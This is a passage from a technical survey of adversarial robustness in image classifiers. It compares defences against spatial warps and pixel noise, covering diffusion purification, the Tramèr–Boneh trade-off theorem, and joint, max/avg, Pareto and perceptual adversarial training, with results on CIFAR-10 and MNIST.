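A purifier leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the attack from the image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise gradually. Their method, DiffPure, first adds a moderate amount of noise to the suspect image $x_a$:

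$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ falls as the chosen time $t^*$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the content of the image.

Nie and colleagues report robust accuracy up to 36 points higher than earlier methods that use adversarial training to resist unseen attacks. That is the largest gain across several attacks, including stAdv, so the gain against warps may be smaller.

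There are reasons to expect a smaller gain there. Nie and colleagues expect the added noise to wash out small local structures, which describes pixel noise better than a displaced outline. They also prove a bound on the distance between the cleaned image and the original. Its first term is the size of the attacker's change in pixel values, and the others grow with the added noise. For a half-pixel shift of a single edge in a 32×32 image, the first term alone is 4.9, nearly ten times the customary L2 budget, so the bound guarantees little. A slightly bent dog also still looks like a realistic photograph, so there is no obvious reason to expect the diffusion model to straighten it.

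*NatADiff* (2025) provides similar evidence from a different attack, which uses a diffusion model to generate realistic images that classifiers mislabel. In its tests, DiffPure stopped PGD noise but did not meaningfully weaken the generated images, and it sometimes lowered the classifier's accuracy. These images were not warps, so the comparison is loose.

Purification also depends on a diffusion model that suits the images. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 89.45% on CIFAR-10 to 69.0% when the same purifier was used on CIFAR-100 images. Some of that drop may be because CIFAR-100 is a harder task, with ten times as many classes.

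### A learned warp for training a segmentation model

*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) trains SAM2 against warps. SAM2 is a model that outlines objects in an image from a few clicks. A second network takes SAM2's internal features and the object's outline as input and predicts a flow field that should make SAM2 fail. Both networks learn from the same backward pass, with the sign of the gradient reversed for the attacking network. This replaces PGD's repeated search steps with one extra pass on the warped image.

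In segmentation, Zhou and colleagues apply the same flow field to the image and its correct outline, so the training label stays right however the object bends. A classifier's label can't be warped this way, so it can become wrong when a 4 starts to look like a 9.

The formula limits each displacement to 0.15. If that figure uses the same −1-to-1 coordinates as PyTorch, it allows movements of 7.5% of the image's width, although Zhou and colleagues describe the deformations as small. They also subtract the average displacement from the field. This zero-mean constraint prevents the attacking network from shifting the whole image, but still permits a rotation about the centre, because the displacements in such a rotation average to zero. The field starts at zero, and the attack begins only after six of the 20 training epochs, once the model has learned to segment ordinary images.

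Zhou and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on 23 others. Their score, out of 100, averages how much the predicted region overlaps the correct one and how accurate the predicted outline is.

| Perturbation during training | Average score on 23 unseen datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 79.9 |
| PGD noise | 79.9 |
| Learned warps only | 80.4 |
| Learned changes of colour and contrast only | 80.7 |
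| Random noise | 80.8 |
| Learned warps and changes of colour and contrast | 81.6 |

Learned warps on their own added half a point, less than random noise did. They seem more useful in combination, since adding them to the colour changes raised the score by 0.9. The full method also made the model's uncertainty better at predicting its errors on unfamiliar data, raising the result from 55.4 to 63.7 on a measure where guessing scores about 50. On the kind of data used in training, the result fell from 86.9 to 81.6. The 23 datasets contain unattacked images, so these scores measure how well the model handles unfamiliar pictures, not how well it resists an optimised warp.

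## Why might robustness to warps and to pixel noise conflict?

The noise-trained MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues was much less robust to shifts than the ordinary one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, gave a reason to think this gap is not an accident of one dataset. They constructed a simple classification task in which a shift can hide exactly the features that remain reliable under noise, and proved that no classifier does well against both attacks on this task.

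### One strong feature and many weak ones

An input in their task is a grid of $d+1$ numbers with a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The number $x_0$ sits at a fixed place and is strong evidence of the label. Each of the others carries only a trace of it:

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\,1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,d, \qquad \eta=\alpha/\sqrt{d}.$$

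Here $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The noise attacker may change every number by up to $2\eta$. The spatial attacker may move $x_0$ to any of $N$ places, swapping it with a weak feature. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, $N$ is 7 × 7 = 49. Rearranging the weak features among themselves does not help the attacker, because they all have the same distribution.

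With $d$ = 10,000 and $\alpha$ = 2, each weak feature has a mean of ±0.02 and the noise bound is 0.04. The strong feature has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. The sum of the weak features has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100. Its mean is also two standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label equally often.

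Noise of 0.04 barely changes the strong feature, lowering its mean from 1 to 0.96 in an image labelled +1. But it moves the mean of every weak feature from +0.02 to −0.02, and so the mean of their sum from 200 to −200. A classifier that uses the weak features is then right only 2.3% of the time.

A spatial attacker, by contrast, moves the strong feature. After a random move, its usual place holds a weak feature, and a classifier that reads that place is right 50.8% of the time. If the attacker can choose which of 49 values lands there, at least one almost certainly has the wrong sign, and accuracy drops to nearly zero.

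The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers in this example.

| What the classifier uses | Untouched | Noise of 0.04 | Worst of 49 moves | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature's place | 97.7% | 97.3% | 0% | 49% |
| Weak features outside the 49 places | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 50% |
| The most accurate weighting of everything | 99.8% | 48% | 3% | 25% |
| The plain sum of the 49 places | 61% | 50% | 61% | 56% |

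Combining the two kinds of evidence gives the highest accuracy on untouched inputs and the lowest under attack. The last classifier has low accuracy on every test but the highest average, because a move within the 49 places can't change their sum.

### Why no classifier escapes

Write $R_\infty(f)$ and $R_{RT}(f)$ for the error rates of a classifier $f$ under the noise attack and the spatial attack. Theorem 2 of Tramèr and Boneh is

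$$\tfrac12\big(R_\infty(f)+R_{RT}(f)\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12-O\big(1/\sqrt{N}\big).$$

The last term is at most some constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$. Always answering +1 gives an error rate of one half under both attacks, so for large $N$ no classifier does much better on average than one that ignores the image. The bound holds for every classifier, including any neural network. It also holds for an attacker who picks the stronger attack for each image, since that attacker succeeds at least as often as the two attacks do on average.

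The proof pairs images with opposite labels. Noise turns an image labelled +1 into one whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. The other image is labelled −1, and its features all point to −1. If the spatial attacker could make that image's strong feature seem to point to +1, the two images would look alike. Any answer that is right for one would be wrong for the other, so the accuracies on the two would add up to one.

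The attacker can move a weak feature into the strong feature's place but can't change the strong feature's value. With 49 places, there are 48 weak features to choose from, and their values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In the example, about eleven of them lie between 0.5 and 1.5, where a strong feature pointing to +1 usually lies. The attacker picks one of these at random, with weights chosen so that its distribution resembles that of a strong feature pointing to +1.

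The disguise isn't perfect because the real strong feature is still among the 49 numbers. Its value of about −1 shifts a sum whose standard deviation is about 7, so the plain sum in the table retains a little accuracy. As $N$ grows, the standard deviation of the sum grows like $\sqrt{N}$, and the effect of this shift shrinks at the rate in the theorem.

For $\alpha$ = 2, $N$ = 49 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh estimated numerically that any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least about 42.5%. For each attack alone, there is a classifier with an error below 10%.

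### Rotations and noise in trained networks

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, looked for a conflict using random rotations and shifts, which are closer to what a camera produces than the worst-case transformation from a grid. Their theorem also starts from one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ and does not move, like the centre pixel of a rotating image. The weak features form a pattern of plus and minus signs, which the random transformation shifts cyclically.

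The pattern comes from a cyclic code, a set of patterns that differ from one another in many places and in which shifting any pattern produces another in the set. A classifier can therefore be accurate on unshifted inputs without tolerating shifts. With a suitable pattern, the most accurate classifier for unshifted inputs gets at least 97% of them right but at most 85% of shifted ones.

Let $a$ be a classifier's accuracy under small L-infinity noise and $s$ its accuracy after a random shift. The theorem gives

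$$s\;\le\;(1-a)\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.6, a classifier with 40% accuracy under noise can have at most 90% accuracy after random shifts. This limit falls to 75% if its accuracy under noise is 50%, and to 60% if its accuracy under noise is 60%.

This is a different and weaker conflict than the one Tramèr and Boneh proved. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy $p$ under noise, and also under shifts because the feature never moves. The limit constrains only classifiers that use the weak features to exceed accuracy $p$ on shifted inputs, and noise can erase those features whether or not the input is shifted. The proof takes a known trade-off between accuracy and noise robustness and applies it to shifted data.

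The supplement to *Can we have it all?* contains a bound in the other direction. If the random shift takes one of $k$ values, then $s$ is at least $(1-1/k)\,a$, so in this model robustness to noise guarantees some robustness to shifts. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theory and the gradual trade-off in their experiments.

Those experiments cover MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. In one set, Kamath and colleagues trained networks on random rotations of up to 60 degrees, up to 90, and so on to 180. Networks trained on wider ranges kept their predictions more often when test images were rotated, but PGD noise changed their predictions more often. In another set, they trained networks against increasingly strong noise, and the networks became less stable under rotation and translation.

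Rotation-equivariant networks showed the same decline in noise robustness when Kamath and colleagues added rotated training images, so their built-in symmetry did not prevent it. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, had found such networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular ones.

The decline is hard to see in networks that were never trained against noise, because they have little robustness to lose. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 network's accuracy under PGD noise of 8/255 was 0.05% after ordinary training and 0.00% after training on rotations. But on MNIST, accuracy under noise of 0.3 fell from about 65% to 20% when the training rotations reached 180 degrees. The average L2 distance to the decision boundary also fell, from about 5 to below 4.

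But 65% is suspiciously high for an undefended network, since Tramèr and Boneh's undefended MNIST network scored 0% at the same nominal bound. Kamath and colleagues rescaled the data before attacking, so their bound of 0.3 may allow a smaller change than Tramèr and Boneh's. A half-turn also makes a 6 look like a 9, so the widest rotations give the network contradictory labels for those digits.

The CIFAR-10 results for training on both are more informative, and the table gives their accuracies for VGG-16. The last column uses random rotations of up to 180 degrees, so it measures typical rather than worst-case accuracy.

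| Training | Untouched | PGD noise, 8/255 | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.05% | 34.0% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Noise, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotations, then noise | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Noise on rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Curriculum | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Rotations, then curriculum | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

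Training against noise alone lowered accuracy under rotation by less than one point, although it lowered accuracy on untouched images by almost 13. The loss in robustness appears when one network has to learn to resist both. Training on one after the other doesn't work, because the network forgets what it learned first. Training on rotated images with added noise gives some robustness to both, but accuracy is 12 points lower under noise and 30 points lower under rotation than for networks trained against that attack alone.

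The curriculum, which Kamath and colleagues call CuSP, makes both tasks harder as training goes on. Each step rotates the image at random, computes PGD noise on the rotated image and trains on the result. The rotation range grows from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees and the noise bound from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255, and each increase coincides with a drop in the learning rate. Compared with full-strength training from the start, this added about 3 points under noise and 8 under rotation. Starting from a network already trained on rotations added another point or two on each.

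Most of the gain under rotation seems to come from increasing the noise gradually. Accuracy under rotation was 61.1% when only the noise increased and the rotation range stayed fixed at 180 degrees, compared with 55.5% when only the range increased and the noise stayed fixed at 8/255.

The large gain from changing the schedule suggests that training limits the networks as much as the task does. Architecture matters too. A ResNet-18 trained on noise and rotations at full strength scored 38.0% under noise and 64.5% under rotation, compared with 32.8% and 53.7% for VGG-16. Because a better network or schedule narrows the trade-off, its measured size doesn't show the best that any classifier can do.

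### Shift invariance and average brightness

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) traces a conflict between the two kinds of robustness to shift invariance. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If its score must stay the same under every cyclic shift, all the weights must be equal. The score and the image's distance from the decision boundary then depend only on the image's total brightness (in signal processing, its DC component).

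Shift invariance can make a classifier far less robust to pixel noise. Take two grey 32×32 images with pixel values of 0.5, one with a single white pixel (1) and the other with a single black pixel (0) at the same place. A classifier that uses only that pixel withstands any noise below 0.5, about sixteen times the usual bound of 8/255. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the total brightness, which differs from that of a plain grey image by 0.5. An attacker can cancel this difference by changing each of the 1,024 pixels by less than 0.0005, about a sixty-fourth of the usual bound.

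A nonlinear classifier can avoid the problem in this example by adding the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and comparing the sum with 1. The sum is 1.5 for the white dot and 0.5 for the black one, wherever the dot is, and the rule withstands noise of up to 0.25. Robustness to noise and invariance to shifts are therefore compatible here, and the difficulty is getting a network to learn such a rule.

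Singla and colleagues use results about infinitely wide networks to show that, in some simple cases, both fully connected and shift-invariant networks produce linear decision boundaries. In those cases, a shift-invariant network would be as fragile as a shift-invariant linear classifier. This may not hold for deep networks trained on photographs.

### How much of this carries over to photographs?

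Tramèr and Boneh write that their distributions are much simpler than real data and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble these distributions. A different training method could change what networks learn.

The proof also depends on how hard it is to tell the strong feature from the weak ones. In the example its value is about 1, well within the range of the weak features. If its value were about 5, with everything else unchanged, a classifier could find the number farthest from zero among the 49 places and return its sign, which would be right more than 99.9% of the time under either attack. The theorem would still hold for very large $N$, because enough weak features would include values near 5 by chance, but it would give no useful limit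 at $N$ = 49. The evidence for "dog" in a photograph is a whole arrangement of edges and colours, which is probably easy to distinguish from weak features, as a value of 5 is here.

The conflict also depends on the noise budget. A bound of $2\eta$ is just enough to reverse the mean of every weak feature. With half that budget, the noise can at most reduce those means to zero. A classifier that uses the weak features outside the 49 places then scores 50% under noise and 97.7% under moves. Its average of 74% is well above the 57.5% limit that follows from the estimate for the full budget.

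Small rotations don't exchange one pixel with another either. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) reuse the model in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*. They defend the exchange as a realistic abstraction of rotating an image about its centre with nearest-neighbour interpolation, in which each output pixel copies a single input pixel. But their experiments use bilinear interpolation, which would blend the strong feature with its neighbours. That could help the attacker, since a half-pixel shift in both directions would spread the feature over four pixels, each with a quarter of its value.

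A more serious difference is that the parts of a photograph move together. When a dog's ear shifts three pixels, the head shifts with it, and a network can in principle recognise the ear by its surroundings. The weak features in the model are independent of one another, so those around the strong feature's original position give no clue to where it moved. Also, a rotation about the centre barely moves the middle of the image, so features there can reach far fewer positions than features at the edges, unless the attacker adds a shift.

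Tramèr and Boneh also point out that rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images have black borders, which a classifier could use to detect the attack. It could use a network trained on rotations and shifts for images with such borders, and a noise-trained network for the rest. This combination would do about as well on average as two separate specialists, which is impossible under the theorem in the toy task when $N$ is large. It is a weak defence, because it fails against an attacker who fills the gaps with a mirror image of the picture, but it does mean that the standard CIFAR-10 test contains a clue that the toy task leaves out.

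The accuracy lost by defending against both attacks is also much smaller on photographs than in the theorem. Rowe and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy. A network trained on whichever attack was worse for each image scored 50.7% under noise and 77.4% under a rotation-translation grid, compared with 53.0% and 82.0% for networks trained against a single attack. The average loss is about 3.5 points, whereas average accuracy in the toy task drops from more than 90% for specialists to at most 57.5% for a single classifier.

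The theorem doesn't predict this conflict for small flow fields, because a displacement of a fraction of a pixel can't carry a feature to dozens of other places. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues saw accuracy against flow fields rise under stronger noise training.

### Ignoring changes that do matter

A network can also be too robust, keeping its prediction even when the image has changed enough to need a new label. Tramèr and colleagues showed this problem, called excessive invariance, in a provably robust MNIST network that they tested on edited digits.

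Excessive invariance differs from the conflict between warps and noise, although both involve a robust model making errors that a less robust one might avoid. In the conflict, the original label is still right but the network no longer predicts it, as when a noise-trained network classifies a shifted 7 as a 2. This lowers robust accuracy, so the standard test detects the problem. Excessive invariance leaves robust accuracy high because the test counts the original label as correct even when it no longer fits the image, so only a comparison with people's labels can detect it.

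More training data, a better schedule or a larger network might ease the conflict. These changes would not fix excessive invariance, because the training itself rewards the wrong answer. The remedy there is a smaller perturbation budget or new labels for the altered images.

Two attacks can also appear to conflict because their budgets are too large. Suppose a warp can turn a particular 4 into some picture, and noise can turn a particular 9 into the same picture. Training on both attacks then gives that picture two labels, 4 and 9. No classifier can get both right, so robust accuracy falls under at least one of the attacks. But a person would give the picture one label, so at least one attack has changed what the image shows.

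The proof by Tramèr and Boneh has the same structure, because it makes images with opposite labels nearly indistinguishable and counts both original labels as correct. People can't judge which label is right in a made-up task, but they can for photographs. Asking them to label the images that a jointly trained network gets wrong would separate real conflicts from budgets that are too loose. The small limits usually used on CIFAR-10 probably produce few such images. On MNIST, with noise of 0.3 and shifts of three pixels on a 28-pixel image, such images could account for some of the measured trade-off.

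## What does it cost to train for warps and pixel noise together?

One network can learn to withstand both rotations and pixel noise. On small images, this lowers accuracy by about five to eight percentage points if the attacker can use only one kind of attack per image, and by more if the attacker can both warp an image and add noise to it. Some papers instead report that training on both kinds of attack raises accuracy. The results differ mostly because the papers use different baselines and warp sizes, and because some test attacks search more thoroughly than others.

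### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh followed their proof about a toy task with experiments on trained networks. They extended adversarial training to several attacks $A_1,\dots,A_n$ in two ways. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each training image and trains on the result with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k} L\big(\theta, A_k(x), y\big)\Big].$$

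The "avg" strategy trains on all the results together:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\big(\theta, A_k(x), y\big)\Big].$$

Suppose an image has a loss of 0.4 under noise and 1.6 under the worst rotation. "Max" trains only on the rotated copy, while "avg" trains on both copies, using their mean loss of 1.0.

Each strategy has a matching measure of success. Union accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every attack, which is its accuracy when the attacker picks the worst attack for each image. Average accuracy is the mean of its accuracies under the separate attacks. A network that scores 70% under noise and 80% under rotation has an average accuracy of 75%, but its union accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how many images both attacks fool.

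Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, as Engstrom and colleagues had. The noise bound was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, half the customary 8/255. They tested each network on 1,000 images. For the spatial attack they searched exhaustively over rotations and shifts, and for the noise they ran PGD with 100 steps and at least 20 restarts.

| Dataset | Training | Untouched | Noise | Rotation and shift | Union |
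|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation and shift only | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, "avg" | 93.6% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, "max" | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |
| MNIST | Noise only | 99.1% | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | Rotation and shift only | 99.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
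| MNIST | Both, "avg" | 99.2% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 82.9% |
| MNIST | Both, "max" | 98.9% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |

A network's union accuracy can't exceed its accuracy under noise, because the attacker can always choose noise. Tramèr and Boneh therefore use the accuracy of the weaker of the two specialists as a ceiling, 71.0% on CIFAR-10 and 91.4% on MNIST. The "max" networks fall short of it by 5.3 and 7.6 points. With 1,000 test images, chance could move each CIFAR-10 accuracy by about three points either way, so the loss there is probably real but its size is uncertain. The half-point difference between "max" and "avg" on CIFAR-10 is too small to distinguish from chance.

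Joint training hardly reduces accuracy on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, both jointly trained networks classify these images more accurately than the network trained on noise alone. Averaged over the two attacks, the "avg" network is 73.0% accurate, while two networks that each specialize in one attack reach 76.8%. This 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points that Rowe and colleagues lost in their TRADES experiments.

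The two attacks also tend to fool the same images. By the figures in the table, the "max" network for CIFAR-10 withstood both attacks on 65.7% of the images and was fooled by both on 20.9%. Noise alone fooled it on 9.5%, and rotation and shift alone on 3.9%. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

Both jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may memorise the training images because they fail to learn features that are robust to both attacks. If so, more training data might reduce the shortfall, but Tramèr and Boneh didn't test this.

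Training against several kinds of noise together can lower robust accuracy more than adding rotations does. When Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against L-infinity, L2 and L1 noise together (the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), the best union accuracy was 52.4%, while the weakest specialist, trained against only one kind of noise, scored 71.8%. Gradient masking caused part of this drop. It flattens the loss, which defeats gradient attacks without removing the images that fool the network. A grid search over rotations doesn't use gradients, so masking can't make a network look robust to it.

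### When the attacker combines a warp with noise

Union accuracy measures robustness to attackers who use one kind of attack per image, but a real attacker could rotate an image and then add noise to it.

To keep such a composed attack comparable with a single one, Tramèr and Boneh make the attacker split one budget, with a share $\beta$ going to one attack and $1-\beta$ to the other. With an equal split on CIFAR-10, the attacker may rotate the image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and add noise of up to 2/255.

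Tramèr and Boneh prove that an attacker gains nothing by splitting the budget between two kinds of Lp noise when the classifier is linear. The most that either kind can lower a linear score is proportional to its share of the budget. If the full budget of one kind lowers the score by 3 and the full budget of the other by 2, an equal split lowers it by 2.5, which is less than the 3 from using the first kind alone.

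Their Theorem 4 shows that rotations behave differently. It covers a toy task with one strong feature and many weak ones, and linear classifiers that give every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest. An attacker who mixes noise with a spatial move fools these classifiers strictly more often than one who picks the better of the two for each input.

This is partly because the spatial attack has diminishing returns. Suppose an input labelled +1 has a strong feature of about 1 and weak features scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker swaps the strong feature with the lowest value in reach, which on average is about −2.2 among 48 weak features and about −1.9 among 24. Halving the number of places in reach therefore still allows about nine tenths of the damage, and the attacker can also use half the noise budget. If each attack alone lowers the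 score by the same amount, an equal split between them lowers it by about 1.4 times that amount.

Networks trained on photographs and digits show the same pattern. The table gives the accuracy of the "max" networks against an attacker who must choose either a warp or pixel noise, and against one who may split the budget between them.

| Dataset | Attacks | Attacker chooses one | Attacker splits the budget |
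|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | noise, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | noise, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity noise and L1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two kinds of noise lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only about three points, but mixing noise with rotation lowers it by nearly ten. The true accuracies may be lower, because Tramèr and Boneh tried random rotations and shifts in the mixture instead of a full grid. The networks were also not trained on mixtures.

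Engstrom and colleagues gave the attacker the full budget of both attacks, adding PGD noise at several bounds to images rotated and shifted either at random or by grid search. Accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the drops from each attack alone, which they took as further evidence that the two kinds of robustness are orthogonal. If some images are vulnerable to both attacks separately, as in the networks of Tramèr and Boneh, a drop this large also means that the combination fools images that withstand each attack alone.

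Combined attacks may also be no easier to see than single ones. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduces an attack that changes an image's colours uniformly. Adding noise to the recolouring hardly raised the LPIPS distance from the original image and sometimes lowered it, so a limit on visible change doesn't rule out combined attacks.

### Joint adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on images that are both warped and noisy. Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang do this in *Joint Adversarial Training*, using small flow fields instead of rotations. Their attacked image is $T(x,\omega)+\delta$, where the flow field $\omega$ warps the original image $x$ and $\delta$ is pixel noise. The flow field moves each pixel by at most 1% of the image's width, or about 0.3 pixels on a 32-pixel-wide image.

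Each step of their attack passes the image through the network twice. The first pass updates the warp, and the second updates the noise on the newly warped image:

$$\omega^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\omega^t + \alpha\,\overrightarrow{\mathrm{sign}}\big(\nabla_\omega L(\theta,\,T(x,\omega^t)+\delta^t,\,y)\big)\Big),$$

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta^t + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\,T(x,\omega^{t+1})+\delta^t,\,y)\big)\Big).$$

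The step sizes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\Pi$ projects each part back into its own budget. The arrow over "sign" marks a version for displacements, which divides each gradient vector by its length and so keeps its direction. It turns a gradient of (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), while the ordinary sign function gives (1, 1).

The second pass matters in training. Zhang and Wang also tried updating the warp and the noise from a single pass, and running two separate attacks in sequence. Networks trained these ways scored 23.8% and 31.8% under the composed attack, compared with 53.1% for the two-pass method.

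Their main CIFAR-10 results are grouped by whether the training attack takes one step or several. The noise bound is 8/255, and every test attack in the table takes 20 steps.

| Training attack | Untouched | Noise | Flow field | Both composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, several steps | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Flow field, several steps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both composed, several steps | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
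| Noise, one step | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Flow field, one step | 94.1% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
| Both composed, one step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

Zhang and Wang base their claim of an all-round improvement on the one-step rows, where joint training beats the noise specialist on every measure and the flow-field specialist on all but untouched images. With several steps, joint training improves accuracy under noise and under the composed attack, but it scores more than ten points below the flow-field specialist under warps and at least nine points below both specialists on untouched images.

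Another test in the same paper casts doubt on the one-step rows. When the noise attack took 100 steps instead of 20, the accuracy of the one-step joint network fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. Networks trained with the same method on noise of 6/255 or less lost only about one percentage point. The large drop means the 20-step attack had not come close to finding the worst noise, which is a common symptom of gradient masking. Zhang and Wang don't report the 100-step accuracy of the one-step noise specialist, so we can't tell whether the joint network is still more accurate.

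Training on weaker noise made the network more robust to strong noise, which is also suspicious. A network trained with noise of 2/255 and warps of 0.1 pixel kept 68.7% accuracy under noise of 8/255. Tramèr and Boneh's network trained only on noise reached 71.0% under noise of 4/255.

A transfer test gives some evidence against gradient masking. Zhang and Wang computed attacks on a second jointly trained network and transferred them to the first, which kept 80% to 85% accuracy. If masked gradients had hidden large weaknesses, the transferred attacks might have done more damage than direct ones. Transferred attacks are often weak, though, so a gradient-free attack would be a better test.

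In the multi-step rows, noise lowers the noise specialist's accuracy by 40.8 points and the flow field lowers it by 40.1. If these drops added exactly, the composed attack would leave 4.8% accuracy, but the measured figure is 11.6%. The drops are therefore roughly additive for tiny flow fields, as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations.

### Pareto adversarial training

"Max" and "avg" training both rely on the trainer choosing attacks of comparable strength. Sun and colleagues found that "max" training turns into plain noise training as the noise bound grows, because the noise loss is then almost always the highest. "Avg" training can also shift toward noise. The researchers propose setting the weight of each attack automatically during training.

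Their spatial attack combines a flow field, which makes local changes, with an affine map, which moves the whole image. The source point for output position $(u,v)$ is

$$A\,(u,\,v,\,1)^{T} + w_F(u,v),$$

where $A$ is the 2×3 matrix of the affine map and $w_F$ is the flow field. The attacker updates both by gradient steps and clips them to separate limits. In the loss plots of Sun and colleagues, the surface for this combined attack was much smoother than the one for rotations and shifts alone.

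The training objective is a weighted sum of four losses: on untouched images ($L_0$), under noise ($L_1$), under flow fields ($L_2$) and under affine maps ($L_3$). At every training step, the program chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ by solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_i L_i-\alpha_j L_j)^2\big]\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[L_i]=r,\;\;\sum_{i=0}^{3}\alpha_i=1,\;\;\alpha_i\ge 0.$$

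The sum of squares makes the weighted losses more equal. If that were the only requirement, a loss twice as large as another would get about half the weight, and a strong noise attack could not dominate training. The number $r$ fixes the total weighted loss from the three attacks, and raising it shifts weight from the untouched images to the attacked ones. Training with many values of $r$ traces an approximate Pareto front, a set of networks that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another.

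The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Each score is the average accuracy over several strengths of one type of attack.

| Training | Noise | Flow field | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 9.3 | 57.3 |
| Noise only | 70.2 | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| Combined spatial attack only | 12.1 | 83.6 | 41.0 |
| "Max" | 52.0 | 85.3 | 40.1 |
| "Avg" | 49.7 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
| Pareto, $r$ = 4 | 51.7 | 80.4 | 66.4 |

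Pareto training beats "avg" by half a point to two points on each attack. Its advantage on untouched images is larger when the training noise is very strong. With a training noise bound of 16/255, Pareto training with $r$ = 3.7 kept 79.7% accuracy on untouched images, compared with 56.4% for "avg". The Pareto network scored about five points lower than "avg" under noise and under flow fields, but 16 points higher under affine maps.

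Sun and colleagues rank methods by adding up the gains over an ordinary network. A large gain against one attack can therefore make up for a poor result against another, even though an attacker who can choose would use the second attack. The accuracies in the affine column are also too high, because they come from a gradient search. The ordinary network keeps 57.3% accuracy in that column, far more than ordinary CIFAR-10 networks keep under a grid search. A grid search on the Pareto network would measure its robustness to rotation much better.

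### Perceptual adversarial training

Another approach skips the list of attacks and trains against one broad threat model that should contain them. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi use their LPIPS-bounded threat model for this, with a bound of ε. Write $\phi(x)$ for the scaled activations that LPIPS compares. Their main attack then looks for the image $x'$ that solves

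$$\max_{x'}\; M(x') - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big).$$

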